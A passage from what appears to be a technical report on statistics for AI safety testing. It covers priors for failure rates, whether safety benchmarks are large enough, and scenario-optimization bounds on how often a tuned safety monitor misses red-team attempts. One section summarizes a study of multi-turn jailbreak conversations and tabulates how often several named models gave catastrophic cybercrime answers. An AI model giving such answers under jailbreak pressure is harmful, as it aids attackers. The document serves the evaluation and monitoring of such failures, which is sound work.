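### Adding a prior

The usual prior for p is uniform, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After N clean trials, the density of p is proportional to (1 − p)^N, and 95% of the probability lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(N + 1)). For N = 3,000 this is 0.0998%, the same as the confidence bound to three digits. The developer can say that p is below 0.1% with 95% probability, but only if the uniform prior was reasonable.

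The prior also implies that, after N clean trials, the next use fails with probability 1/(N + 2), which is 0.033% for N = 3,000. The chance of at least one failure in the next M uses is M/(N + M + 1). After 3,000 clean trials, that is 25% for 1,000 uses and 99.7% for a million. This expression is almost the same as the exchangeability bound, but it is the probability of a failure given a clean test, and it depends on the prior.

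Winkler and colleagues object that a uniform prior is far from neutral, since it gives even odds that p is above 50%. Other supposedly uninformative priors can give very different limits after a run with no failures. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, lowers the 95% limit for the chatbot from 0.100% to 0.064%. Priors with still more weight at the two ends can make the limit arbitrarily small. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues instead base their prior on the old agent's record, with a mean risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% limit is 0.11%, about one sixteenth of the rule of three's 1.8%. Most of that difference comes from the prior. An AI developer could likewise base a prior on an earlier model's record, but would have to defend the assumption that the new model resembles the earlier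 one.

They also warn against putting an upper bound into a further calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. Using that bound as the rate gives a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, which affects 1 in 250,000 babies. A prior based on expert advice gives an average false-positive rate of 0.007% and a probability of 5.3%, so the cautious figure made the disorder look less likely. A developer could make the same mistake by using an upper bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate to decide whether a particular alarm is genuine.

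### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur avoids a full prior by comparing just two hypotheses, a higher failure rate p₁ and a lower rate rp₁. The examples use r = 0.5, a halving of the failure rate. A clean run of N trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − rp₁)]^N.

A value close to 1 means that the result hardly matters. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. These are the shifts in the odds from a clean run of that length and from a run with one failure, converted from Kaur's figures:

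| Higher rate, with half of it as the alternative | Clean run of 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times toward the lower rate | 1.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.9 times toward the higher rate |

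Kaur defines the crossing rate as the failure rate at which a clean run and a single failure carry equal weight as evidence. It is about ln(1/r)/(2N(1 − r)), or 0.133% for 520 prompts. Above this rate a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure, and below it the reverse is true. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that clean benchmarks are worthless. The result is less striking than it sounds, because above twice the crossing rate, 0.27%, a single failure also counts in the system's favor. At a rate of 1%, for example, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one suggests a lower rate. A clean run outweighs a failure that still counts against the system only between 0.133% and 0.27%.

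Distinguishing two nearby rates takes more trials than bounding one. A clean run of 2,995 trials, enough for a limit of 0.1%, shifts the odds between 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of only 4.5, because a system at 0.05% would pass just 22% of the time. A tenfold shift takes 4,602 clean trials, and the number grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. The shift also depends heavily on the acceptable rate r. If r were 0.01% instead of 0.05%, the same 2,995 trials would shift the odds by a factor of about 15.

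The required shift in the odds depends on how bad each wrong decision would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. A test with no failures then has to shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 trials if the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures cannot shift the odds even twofold if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%.

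Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites, first testing whether each could detect a halving of the failure rate, with 8,000 simulated tests for each combination of size and rate. Half of the suites would detect it at least 80% of the time at a failure rate of 8%, but none would at 1%, which Kaur takes as typical of leading models. At that rate, the chance of detection ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100, and was 22.6% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models compared.

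Supporting a limit on the failure rate of a single model is easier. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time. A run with no failures supports a limit of 0.57% on AdvBench and 0.14% on SafetyBench.

The audit covers the size of the suites, not the quality of their prompts. Kaur assumed failure rates based on published estimates and applied the same rates to every suite, although the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A SafetyBench run with no failures would bound the rate of wrong answers, not harmful ones. The finding that these suites are too small for rare failures still holds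 because it depends on the number of prompts. The calculation is probably optimistic about what the suites can detect, since it treats all the prompts as independent.

### Certificates for conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, use the Clopper-Pearson method with whole conversations as trials. They took 68 harmful goals from an existing benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less openly harmful questions, of which the researchers kept 100. They then linked pairs of questions that were similar in meaning without being near-duplicates. A conversation is a series of five different questions, chosen in one of four ways:

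- at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak (text meant to override safety training) to each question
- along a path of linked questions
- along a path whose last question is close to the harmful goal
- adaptively, favoring questions closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal

The adaptive method changes course within a conversation, but each conversation starts afresh under the same rules. The conversations are therefore still i.i.d., and the bound applies. For each goal and method, the researchers sampled 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer in them was catastrophic. They report the median lower and upper limits of the two-sided 95% intervals. For the cybercrime goals these were:

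| Model | Random with jailbreak | Linked path | Path ending near the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
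| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The results depend heavily on how the conversations are sampled. Random questions with jailbreaks produced the most failures from DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large and the fewest from Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Sending the questions one at a time, without a conversation, gave much lower failure rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above the single-question rate in 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and sampling method.

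Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. With no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the failure rate is 7.1%, the lowest this design can produce. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the intervals narrowed little beyond that, but 3,000 conversations without a failure would lower the limit to 0.12%. The medians in the table are not 95% intervals for any failure rate. Even if the method works as intended, as many as 14 of each model's 272 intervals across the two categories may be expected to miss the true failure rate.

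Each certificate covers only the conversations that its sampling method can produce. It leaves out questions beyond the chosen 100, conversations of other lengths, and attackers who use what they learned in one conversation in the next. In follow-up tests on a single goal, longer conversations generally raised the limits for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. The intervals are also calculated as if GPT-4o's verdicts were correct, with no allowance for failures it missed. The certificates do not forecast failures in deployment, because the sampling methods are not based on how often real users hold such conversations.

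### Clean tests of a task in stages

Some tests divide a dangerous task into milestones and start an AI agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues ask what zero successes on such a test imply about a campaign of many attempts. In their example, a task has four milestones, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. They want 97.5% confidence that a campaign has at most a 1% chance of completing the task.

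Suppose first that any failed attempt sends the agent back to the start. The worst case consistent with the record is a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 2.5%. At that rate, four successes in a row have a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. In a campaign of B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This stays under 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 clean trials keep the chance under 1% for only 10 attempts.

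Multiplying the four rates gives a far lower limit than 40 trials of the whole task could, but it requires strong assumptions. The agent must have no way around a milestone, and its chance of success on each attempt must be no higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. A limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose that 5% of campaigns use a strategy that always works and the rest use one that never does. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 5% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both with one attempt at each, but the true chance is 5%. Tests that start from prepared states cannot detect this difference, so the developer has to justify the assumption another way.

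## Bounding the failure rate of a safeguard tuned on the red-team attempts

If a developer adjusts a safeguard until it blocks all N attempts, a clean record on those attempts is guaranteed, so the upper limit on the failure rate calculated for a fixed system may be too low. The error depends on how much the developer could adjust. Suppose a developer tunes a monitor until it catches all of 1,000 attempts and then applies the fixed-system formula, which gives a 95% limit of 0.30%. If the monitor has one adjustable setting, the limit is still valid. With two settings, it can be wrong in 20% of repeated exercises instead of 5%, and with ten, in 99.9%. These figures come from the theory of scenario programs, which also supplies the corrected limits.

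### Writing the tuning as a scenario program

A scenario program needs variables to choose, constraints to satisfy and a quantity to minimize. Consider a monitor that combines ten already trained detectors, each of which assigns a number to every conversation. The monitor multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the conversation if the total is at least 1. The variables are the ten weights, so the number of variables, d, is 10. The cut-off doesn't need a variable, because a different positive cut-off would only rescale the weights.

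Each red-team attempt adds one constraint, which is that the monitor must flag that attempt. If w is the list of weights and aᵢ is the list of detector readings for attempt i, the constraint is w·aᵢ ≥ 1, where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. The weights that satisfy one constraint lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a convex set. The weights that satisfy all N constraints also form a convex set.

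The quantity to minimize is false alarms, measured on a fixed collection of harmless conversations. Counting false alarms directly would make the problem non-convex, because the count jumps whenever a conversation crosses the cut-off. A convex substitute is the average harmless score, with negative scores counted as zero. This average is never smaller than the share of harmless conversations flagged, since every flagged conversation adds at least 1 to the total. Writing hⱼ for the readings on harmless conversation j, the program is:

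minimize the average of max(0, w·hⱼ), subject to w·aᵢ ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, N.

The theory bounds the violation probability V, which here is the chance that the tuned monitor misses a new attempt from the same distribution. It doesn't bound false alarms, so the developer has to measure those on harmless conversations not used in the tuning. The detectors must also be trained on other data, because if the developer retrained them on the same N attempts, those attempts would have shaped more than the ten weights.

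The program must also have exactly one solution. Adding a detector that always outputs 1 ensures at least one solution, because a weight of 1 on that detector alone flags everything. If several solutions are equally good, a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the smallest weights, selects one.

### A monitor with one setting

The simplest case is a monitor with one detector that flags every conversation scoring at or above an adjustable threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, so the best choice is the highest one that still catches all N attempts, which is the lowest score among those attempts.

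The monitor then misses a new attempt only if that attempt scores lower than all N attempts in the sample. If no two scores are equal, each of the N + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the lowest, so the expected miss rate is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.1% for N = 1,000. Ties can only reduce this rate. The argument assumes only that the N + 1 attempts are exchangeable, and conformal prediction uses the same symmetry for much more general safeguards.

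A confidence bound requires i.i.d. attempts. Consider the lowest-scoring fraction ε of all possible harmful attempts. The monitor misses more than ε of new attempts only if none of the N attempts fell into that fraction, which has probability

P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)^N.

This is the same formula as for a clean run on a fixed system, so at N = 1,000 and 95% confidence the limit is again 0.30%. Tuning a single threshold therefore does not loosen the bound. It can cause more false alarms, because one harmful attempt with an unusually low score lowers the threshold to that score.

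### Several settings

With more variables, the sample can mislead the developer in more ways. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for any convex scenario program with d variables and N i.i.d. scenarios,

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

For d = 1 the sum has one term, (1 − ε)^N, which gives the threshold bound. For larger d the right-hand side is the Clopper-Pearson sum with d − 1 in place of k. A monitor with d settings that catches all N attempts therefore has the same limit as a fixed system that failed on d − 1 of them. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, setting the sum equal to 5% gives a limit of 1.57%, more than five times the limit for one setting. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developer would need about 15,700 attempts, compared with 2,995 for one setting.

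For ten variables and a limit of 1%, 95% confidence requires about 1,570 scenarios. Campi and Garatti calculate that lowering the error probability β to 1 in 100,000 requires 2,942, compared with 8,675 under the best earlier bound for the same guarantee.

The proof uses convexity to limit the number of support constraints, which are constraints whose removal changes the solution. The idea comes from *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005). A convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however large N is. With two variables, for example, the lowest point of a region with straight edges is normally a corner where two edges meet, and removing any other edge doesn't move it. Similarly, at most ten of the 1,000 attempts determine the ten weights. Without convexity, the number of support constraints can be as large as N, and the theorem no longer applies.

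This limit bounds the expected miss rate. If the monitor misses a new attempt, adding that attempt to the sample would change the solution, so the new attempt would be a support constraint in the program with N + 1 attempts. At most d of those N + 1 attempts are support constraints, so by symmetry the new one is among them with probability at most d/(N + 1). For ten settings (d = 10) and 1,000 attempts (N = 1,000), the bound is 1.0%.

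The full distribution of V takes one more step. Suppose that the program always has exactly d support constraints, and let α be the violation probability of the solution computed from just d attempts. In a larger sample of m attempts, these d are the support constraints if the solution handles all the others, which has probability (1 − α)^(m − d). There are C(m, d) equally likely ways to pick d attempts from m, and exactly one of them is the right one. If F is the distribution of α, this means that

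C(m, d) ∫ (1 − α)^(m − d) dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

F(α) = α^d is the only distribution that satisfies all these equations. Setting m = N and integrating over values of α above ε gives the sum in the theorem.

Campi and Garatti call a problem fully supported if it has exactly d support constraints, and the theorem holds with equality for these problems. One of their examples is the narrowest straight strip, measured vertically, that covers 1,650 random points. Three variables define the strip and three points always determine it, so the probability that it covers at least 99% of the distribution is almost exactly 99.999%. The smallest disk around the same points also has three variables, but two points far apart can determine it, so 99.999% is only a lower limit on the probability that the disk covers at least 99% of the distribution.

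A developer could instead tune on half the attempts and test on the other half, but in a fully supported problem this gives a worse limit. After tuning ten weights on 500 attempts, the expected miss rate is 2.0%, so the other 500 attempts should produce about ten misses, for which the Clopper-Pearson limit is 3.4%. A test with no misses would give a limit of 0.6%, but that happens less than once in 1,000 exercises. Separate testing compares better if few of the attempts determine the weights, and it doesn't require convexity. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) uses extra test results to tighten the scenario bound.

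### Leaving some attempts uncaught

Catching every attempt may cause too many false alarms. A developer with one threshold might ignore the k lowest-scoring attempts and set the threshold at the next lowest score. The monitor then misses k of the N attempts in the sample, and it misses more than ε of new ones only if at most k attempts fell into the lowest-scoring fraction ε. The probability is

P(V > ε) = Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), with i running from 0 to k.

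This is exactly the Clopper-Pearson equation for k failures in N trials. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020) derive it for uniformly distributed samples in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, and it holds for any continuous distribution of scores. With N = 1,000 and k = 5, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.05%. The limit is the same whether the monitor was fixed in advance and missed five attempts or the developer chose the threshold to miss five.

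For d variables, Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, proved that the limit holds with confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, where i runs from 0 to k + d − 1.

The developer may use any rule to choose the k attempts, such as repeatedly dropping the one whose removal most reduces false alarms, but the tuned monitor must miss every dropped attempt. The factor in front accounts for the choice among many subsets. It is 1 when d = 1, and it grows quickly. For ten settings and ten dropped attempts, it is 92,378, which makes the limit 4.9% at N = 1,000.

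Romao and colleagues remove this factor by restricting how the developer drops attempts. The developer solves the program, drops a batch of d attempts that includes those determining the solution, and solves it again. For ten settings and one batch of ten, the limit falls from 4.9% to 2.8%. The developer cannot drop attempts one at a time, and the proof requires that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution, a condition called non-degeneracy.

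Both results apply to a k chosen in advance. In practice a developer is likely to try several values, compare their false alarms and pick a compromise. The developer then has to divide β among the values tried, as when choosing among several builds. With a single threshold and the ten values of k from 0 to 9, each value's share of β is 0.5%, and the limit for k = 5 rises from 1.05% to 1.41%.

Campi and Garatti illustrate this trade-off with a curved strip, defined by five variables and fitted to 2,000 data points. A narrower strip predicts new points more precisely but misses more of them. The strip that covers every point has a width of 6.08 and a limit of 1.7% on the probability of missing a new point. Dropping ten points reduces the width to 4.32 and raises the limit to 3.1%. Dropping 90 reduces the width to 2.06 and raises the limit to 9.7%. All ten limits they calculate hold at once,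 with a one-in-a-billion chance of error, so the reader can choose among them after seeing the widths.

### A bound based on the observed complexity

The theorem for d variables assumes that all d settings matter, even when the sample shows that some don't. For example, a monitor may have ten weights while only three of the 1,000 attempts determine them. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, showed that the complexity s, the smallest number of attempts from which the same solution could be rebuilt, is a better guide to V than the number of variables. Two tuned safeguards can both catch every attempt in the sample and still have very different miss rates, and s accounts for most of this difference.

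The developer solves the program, finds s and then looks up the limit ε(s). Wooding and colleagues give the equation their Scen-Opt toolbox uses. For s below N, ε(s) = 1 − t, where t is the only number between 0 and 1 that solves

(β/N) Σ C(i, s) t^(i − s) = C(N, s) t^(N − s), with i running from s to N − 1.

If s = N, the limit is 1. An equivalent form is easier to read. Let X be the number of failures in N independent trials with failure rate ε. Then ε(s) is the rate at which

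P(X = s) = [β/(Nε)] × P(X > s).

The factor β/N appears because s could have taken N different values below N, and the proof allots each an equal share of the error. These are the limits for N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, next to those from the theorem for a number of variables known in advance:

| Number of variables (d) or observed complexity (s) | Limit with d known in advance | Limit ε(s) from the observed complexity |
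|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.45% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.68% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 0.88% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 1.06% |
| 5 | 0.91% | 1.40% |
| 10 | 1.57% | 2.17% |
| 15 | 2.18% | 2.87% |
| 20 | 2.78% | 3.55% |
| 50 | 6.18% | 7.32% |

A complexity of 0 means that the developer's starting settings already caught every attempt, so the developer left them unchanged. If the developer had committed to those settings beforehand, the clean run would give a limit of 0.30%. The limit is instead 0.45% because the developer was ready to change the settings after seeing the attempts.

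For the monitor with ten weights, the after-the-fact bound is lower despite this penalty if few attempts matter. With s = 3, the limit is 1.06% instead of 1.57%. The two methods give almost the same limit at s = 6, and above that the theorem for d variables is better. The developer should pick a method before seeing s, or split β equally between the two and use the lower limit. The difference can be much greater in large programs. A monitor with 50 weights that depend on only five attempts has a limit of 1.40% instead of 6.18%. As a rule of thumb, the intervals for V are centered on s/N, as Garatti and Campi (2021) showed in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*.

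The same calculation also works when the monitor misses some attempts. Scen-Opt offers a relaxed program that permits misses but adds a penalty for each, proportional to how far the attempt falls short of the cut-off. Every missed attempt then counts toward s, along with the caught attempts needed to rebuild the solution. If the monitor with ten weights misses ten attempts and five caught attempts are needed to rebuild the solution, s is 15 and the limit is 2.87%. The sampling-and-discarding bound for ten dropped attempts was 4.9%, and the developer had to fix the number of misses beforehand, whereas in the relaxed program the penalty determines that number.

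Garatti and Campi suggest finding s by removing the constraints one at a time, solving again and counting how often the solution changes. This can fail if the sample contains duplicates. If the lowest-scoring attempt appears twice, removing either copy leaves the threshold unchanged, so the count is 0 even though one attempt determines the threshold. Red-team samples may well contain duplicates, especially if testers draw prompts from a fixed library with replacement. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) notes that in convex problems, non-degeneracy often just means that probability is not concentrated in this way.

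The upper limit from Scen-Opt remains valid with duplicates as long as s is the size of a set of constraints that reproduces the solution. Scen-Opt looks for such a set by selecting the constraints that appear to affect the solution, checking that they reproduce it and removing any that aren't needed. With duplicates, the set it finds may be larger than the smallest one, which makes the limit looser but still valid because ε(s) rises with s. Scen-Opt also gives a lower limit on V, but duplicates can invalidate it. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) argues that, for more complicated problems, the work of finding s typically grows exponentially with N and the resulting bound is still conservative.

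Developers often think of further requirements after tuning. Suppose the monitor catches all 1,000 attempts, but the developer now wants to know how often it will raise the alarm before the third message. Applying the Clopper-Pearson bound to the late alarms would repeat the original mistake, because the same attempts shaped the monitor. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) give a valid bound without new data in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*. The developer counts the attempts that either determine the weights or fail the new requirement, and uses this count in place of s. If three attempts determine the weights and the alarm came late on 12 others, the count is 15, so the monitor will miss or catch too late at most 2.87% of new attempts. The new requirement can be non-convex, since it plays no part in the tuning.

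### Use in robot and control verification

Engineers use the one-variable program to check robot controllers. In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) run a controller from random starting points and give each run a robustness score, which is positive if the robot behaved acceptably. The lowest score among N runs corresponds to the monitor's threshold. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a fraction ε of new runs will score below it. If that lowest score is positive, the controller will also behave unacceptably in at most a fraction ε of new runs. Akella and colleagues tested the method 360 times on random numbers from three known distributions, with 5,000 samples each time, and every bound was correct.

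A red-team test could use a graded score in the same way. If a judge rates how close each attempt came to a failure, the worst rating among N attempts bounds the rating of nearly all new ones. The worst rating also shows how much margin the system had, which a count of zero failures does not.

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) apply scenario bounds to agents trained by trial and error. They sample an agent's runs, label each as safe or unsafe, and fit two boundaries around the states that lead to safe behavior, one stricter than the other. A generative model then produces new states between the boundaries, where the agent's safety is in doubt, and the agent trains on them. The guarantee assumes that the sampled runs are representative of deployment. Further training changes the agent, so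 a guarantee for the new version requires new runs.

### Prompts that fail only some of the time

In all these programs, the developer knows whether a given setting handles a given attempt. But a language model's answers are random, so a prompt may fail on only one try in 50, and the developer has to estimate its failure probability from repeated responses. The uncertainty then comes from both the finite sample of prompts and the finite number of responses to each.

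Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem for agents that perform many tasks. They sample tasks at random, run the agent several times on each, and bound how often it will perform acceptably on a new task. Prompts can replace tasks, and responses can replace runs. Suppose a developer tolerates a failure probability of up to 1% on each prompt. For each of N prompts, the developer computes an upper limit on the failure probability, and this limit is wrong with probability at most γ. Let k be the number of prompts whose limit is above 1%.

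Some of the other N − k limits may be too low. The theorem therefore requires only that at least K of them be correct and treats the remaining N − K prompts as failures. The share of prompts with a failure probability above 1% is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, where ε solves

Σ C(N − k, i) (1 − γ)^i γ^(N − k − i) − (1 − β/(N + 1)) = Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N − j).

The index i runs from K to N − k on the left, and j runs from 0 to N − K on the right. The first sum is the probability that at least K limits are correct, and the last sum is the Clopper-Pearson sum for N − K failures. The term β/(N + 1) lets the developer try every K and keep the best result.

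Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a γ of roughly β/N. For 1,000 prompts and β = 5%, this is 0.005%, and a prompt needs 986 clean responses to get a limit of 1% on its failure probability. If every prompt gets this limit, the best choice is K = 998, and at most 1.5% of prompts have a failure probability above 1%. In their experiments on four simulated environments, the certified level of safety never exceeded the level they measured from ten million runs in each.

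If the developer sets the tolerated 1% in advance, a shorter argument gives a tighter upper limit. It treats repeated testing as an imperfect judge of whether a prompt's failure probability is above 1%. A prompt above 1% has at least a 95% chance of producing a failure in 299 responses, so the detection rate h is at least 95%. If none of 1,000 prompts produces a failure, the share of prompts that would produce one in 299 responses is at most 0.30%, and the share with a failure probability above 1% is at most 0.30%/0.95, or 0.31%. This takes 299,000 responses instead of 986,000. Both calculations assume that the developer fixed the system before drawing the prompts, and neither corrects for tuning on them.

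A limit on the share of weak prompts is useful when people will send the same prompt many times, as attackers may do once they find one that sometimes works. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a robot that stays in one warehouse, where its long-run performance matters more than a single slip. For claims about the next response to a new prompt, they recommend running each task once. If 299,000 responses, each to a different random prompt, include no failures, we can put an upper limit of 0.001% on the failure rate per response. We can't do so if the same number of responses is spread over 1,000 prompts, because prompts that always fail could make up 0.3% of the population and still be absent from the sample about 5% of the time.

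## What to do when the safeguard is not a convex problem

Tuning the monitor with ten weights was a convex problem, but tuning many other safeguards is not. A set of settings is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. A crescent, for example, is not convex, because the line between its tips crosses the gap. Even for a simple monitor, the settings that catch an attempt may not form a convex set. Suppose a monitor raises the alarm if detector A's reading reaches one cut-off or detector B's reaches another, and an attempt reads 3 on both. Cut-offs of 2 for A and 9 for B catch the attempt, and so do 9 for A and 2 for B, but the setting halfway between them, 5.5 for both, misses it.

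Two prompts have no average, and a blocking rule is either on or off. A developer can average the weights of two neural networks, but the result may perform badly even if both networks perform well. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's behavior unchanged. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes the two units identical, so the network loses any difference between what they computed.

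In a convex problem with d variables, at most d attempts determine the solution, and the monitor normally only just catches them. Neither fact holds in general for non-convex problems. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) shows that an attempt caught by a wide margin can still matter, because removing it may allow a better setting elsewhere. Several different groups of attempts may also lead to the same solution, which is an anomaly in convex problems but almost the norm in non-convex ones. According to *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019), engineers considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems until a general theory appeared in 2018.

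### A bound that does not need convexity

In that theory, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) evaluate the guarantee only after finding the solution, from the number of attempts needed to rebuild it. A counting argument shows why this can work without convexity. Pick any s of the N attempts in advance and build a safeguard from them alone. The other N − s attempts are then a fresh test of that safeguard, and if its miss rate is above ε, it passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − s). There are C(N, s) ways to pick the s attempts and N possible values of s below N, so the total error stays within β if

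N · C(N, s) · (1 − ε)^(N − s) = β.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the set of acceptable settings. The resulting limit is loose because the argument adds up the errors of all possible subsets as if they never overlapped.

Garatti and Campi prove a much tighter limit under three conditions:

- the order of the attempts does not affect the decision
- adding attempts that the safeguard already handles leaves it unchanged
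- adding an attempt that it does not handle changes it

Any procedure that finds the best setting able to handle every attempt, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, meets these conditions. If the best setting already handles a new attempt, the attempt can rule out only other settings, so the best one stays best. If it doesn't, the attempt rules it out and the decision has to change. The limit is the same ε(s) as for the convex monitor whose complexity the developer observed after tuning. For 3,000 attempts and 95% confidence, the two arguments give:

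| Attempts needed to rebuild the safeguard (s) | Limit from the counting argument | Limit ε(s) under the three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 75% | 53% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% |

Garatti and Campi tested the limit ε(s) on a problem in which each scenario rules out the region below an upside-down V. They solved it 500 times, with 400 new scenarios each time and β set to one in 10,000. The complexity ranged from 1 to 9, and the true violation probability was below the limit in all 500 runs.

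The tighter theorem for a number of variables known in advance does not extend to non-convex problems, even if s can never exceed some number d. Garatti and Campi construct a problem in which s is at most 2. If the theorem applied, then with two scenarios the violation probability would exceed 90% in at most 19% of exercises, but it is 100% in half of them.

The confidence also applies to all values of s together. It doesn't mean that the limit is right in 95% of the exercises in which s is 3. Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, proves that the observed complexity alone cannot support that stronger claim. In one example, two independent scores each have a threshold set at the largest value in the sample. The complexity is 1 if the same case has both of the largest values and 2 otherwise,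 but the violation probability has the same distribution either way.

### Counting the attempts that matter

Since ε(s) rises with s, the developer can use an overestimate of s instead of searching for the smallest possible value. Garatti and Campi describe a simple way to get one in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*. The developer removes one attempt and solves the problem again. If the solution changes, the developer puts the attempt back. Otherwise, it stays out. After going through all the attempts once, the developer counts those that remain. For 3,000 attempts, this takes up to 3,000 further optimizations, each of which must find the true optimum. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) avoids the repeated solving for robots that plan a path in many small steps, by counting every scenario that affects any step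 of the calculation.

Some problems have a structure that makes it easy to count the attempts that matter. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which each scenario only sets required levels for a fixed number of quantities. For example, a safeguard might consist of many on-off rules, with each attempt requiring some minimum strictness in each of five categories of harm. The attempt with the strictest requirement in each category determines which combinations of rules are acceptable, so at most five attempts matter. With 3,000 attempts, the miss rate is at most 0.30% at 95% confidence. This limit holds for any acceptable combination, even if the developer never finds the best one. Gallo and colleagues applied the method to choosing which power plants to run, using Spanish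 demand data, and lost little precision compared with the general theory.

### Networks that depend on every attempt

Fine-tuning a neural network usually breaks the second condition. Each attempt in the training data changes the weights slightly, even if the network already handled it, so rebuilding exactly the same weights may require every attempt. In that case, s = N and the limit on the failure rate is 100%. The network may still be an excellent safeguard, but the theory provides no evidence that it is.

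A better formula would not remove this obstacle. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) shows that, at any confidence above 50%, a valid limit based on s alone cannot be lower than s/N. It also proves that the necessary margin above s/N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as fast as when estimating the failure rate of a fixed system. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) constructs cases in which ε(s) is wrong with probability arbitrarily close to β, so nobody can lower the whole curve without further assumptions.

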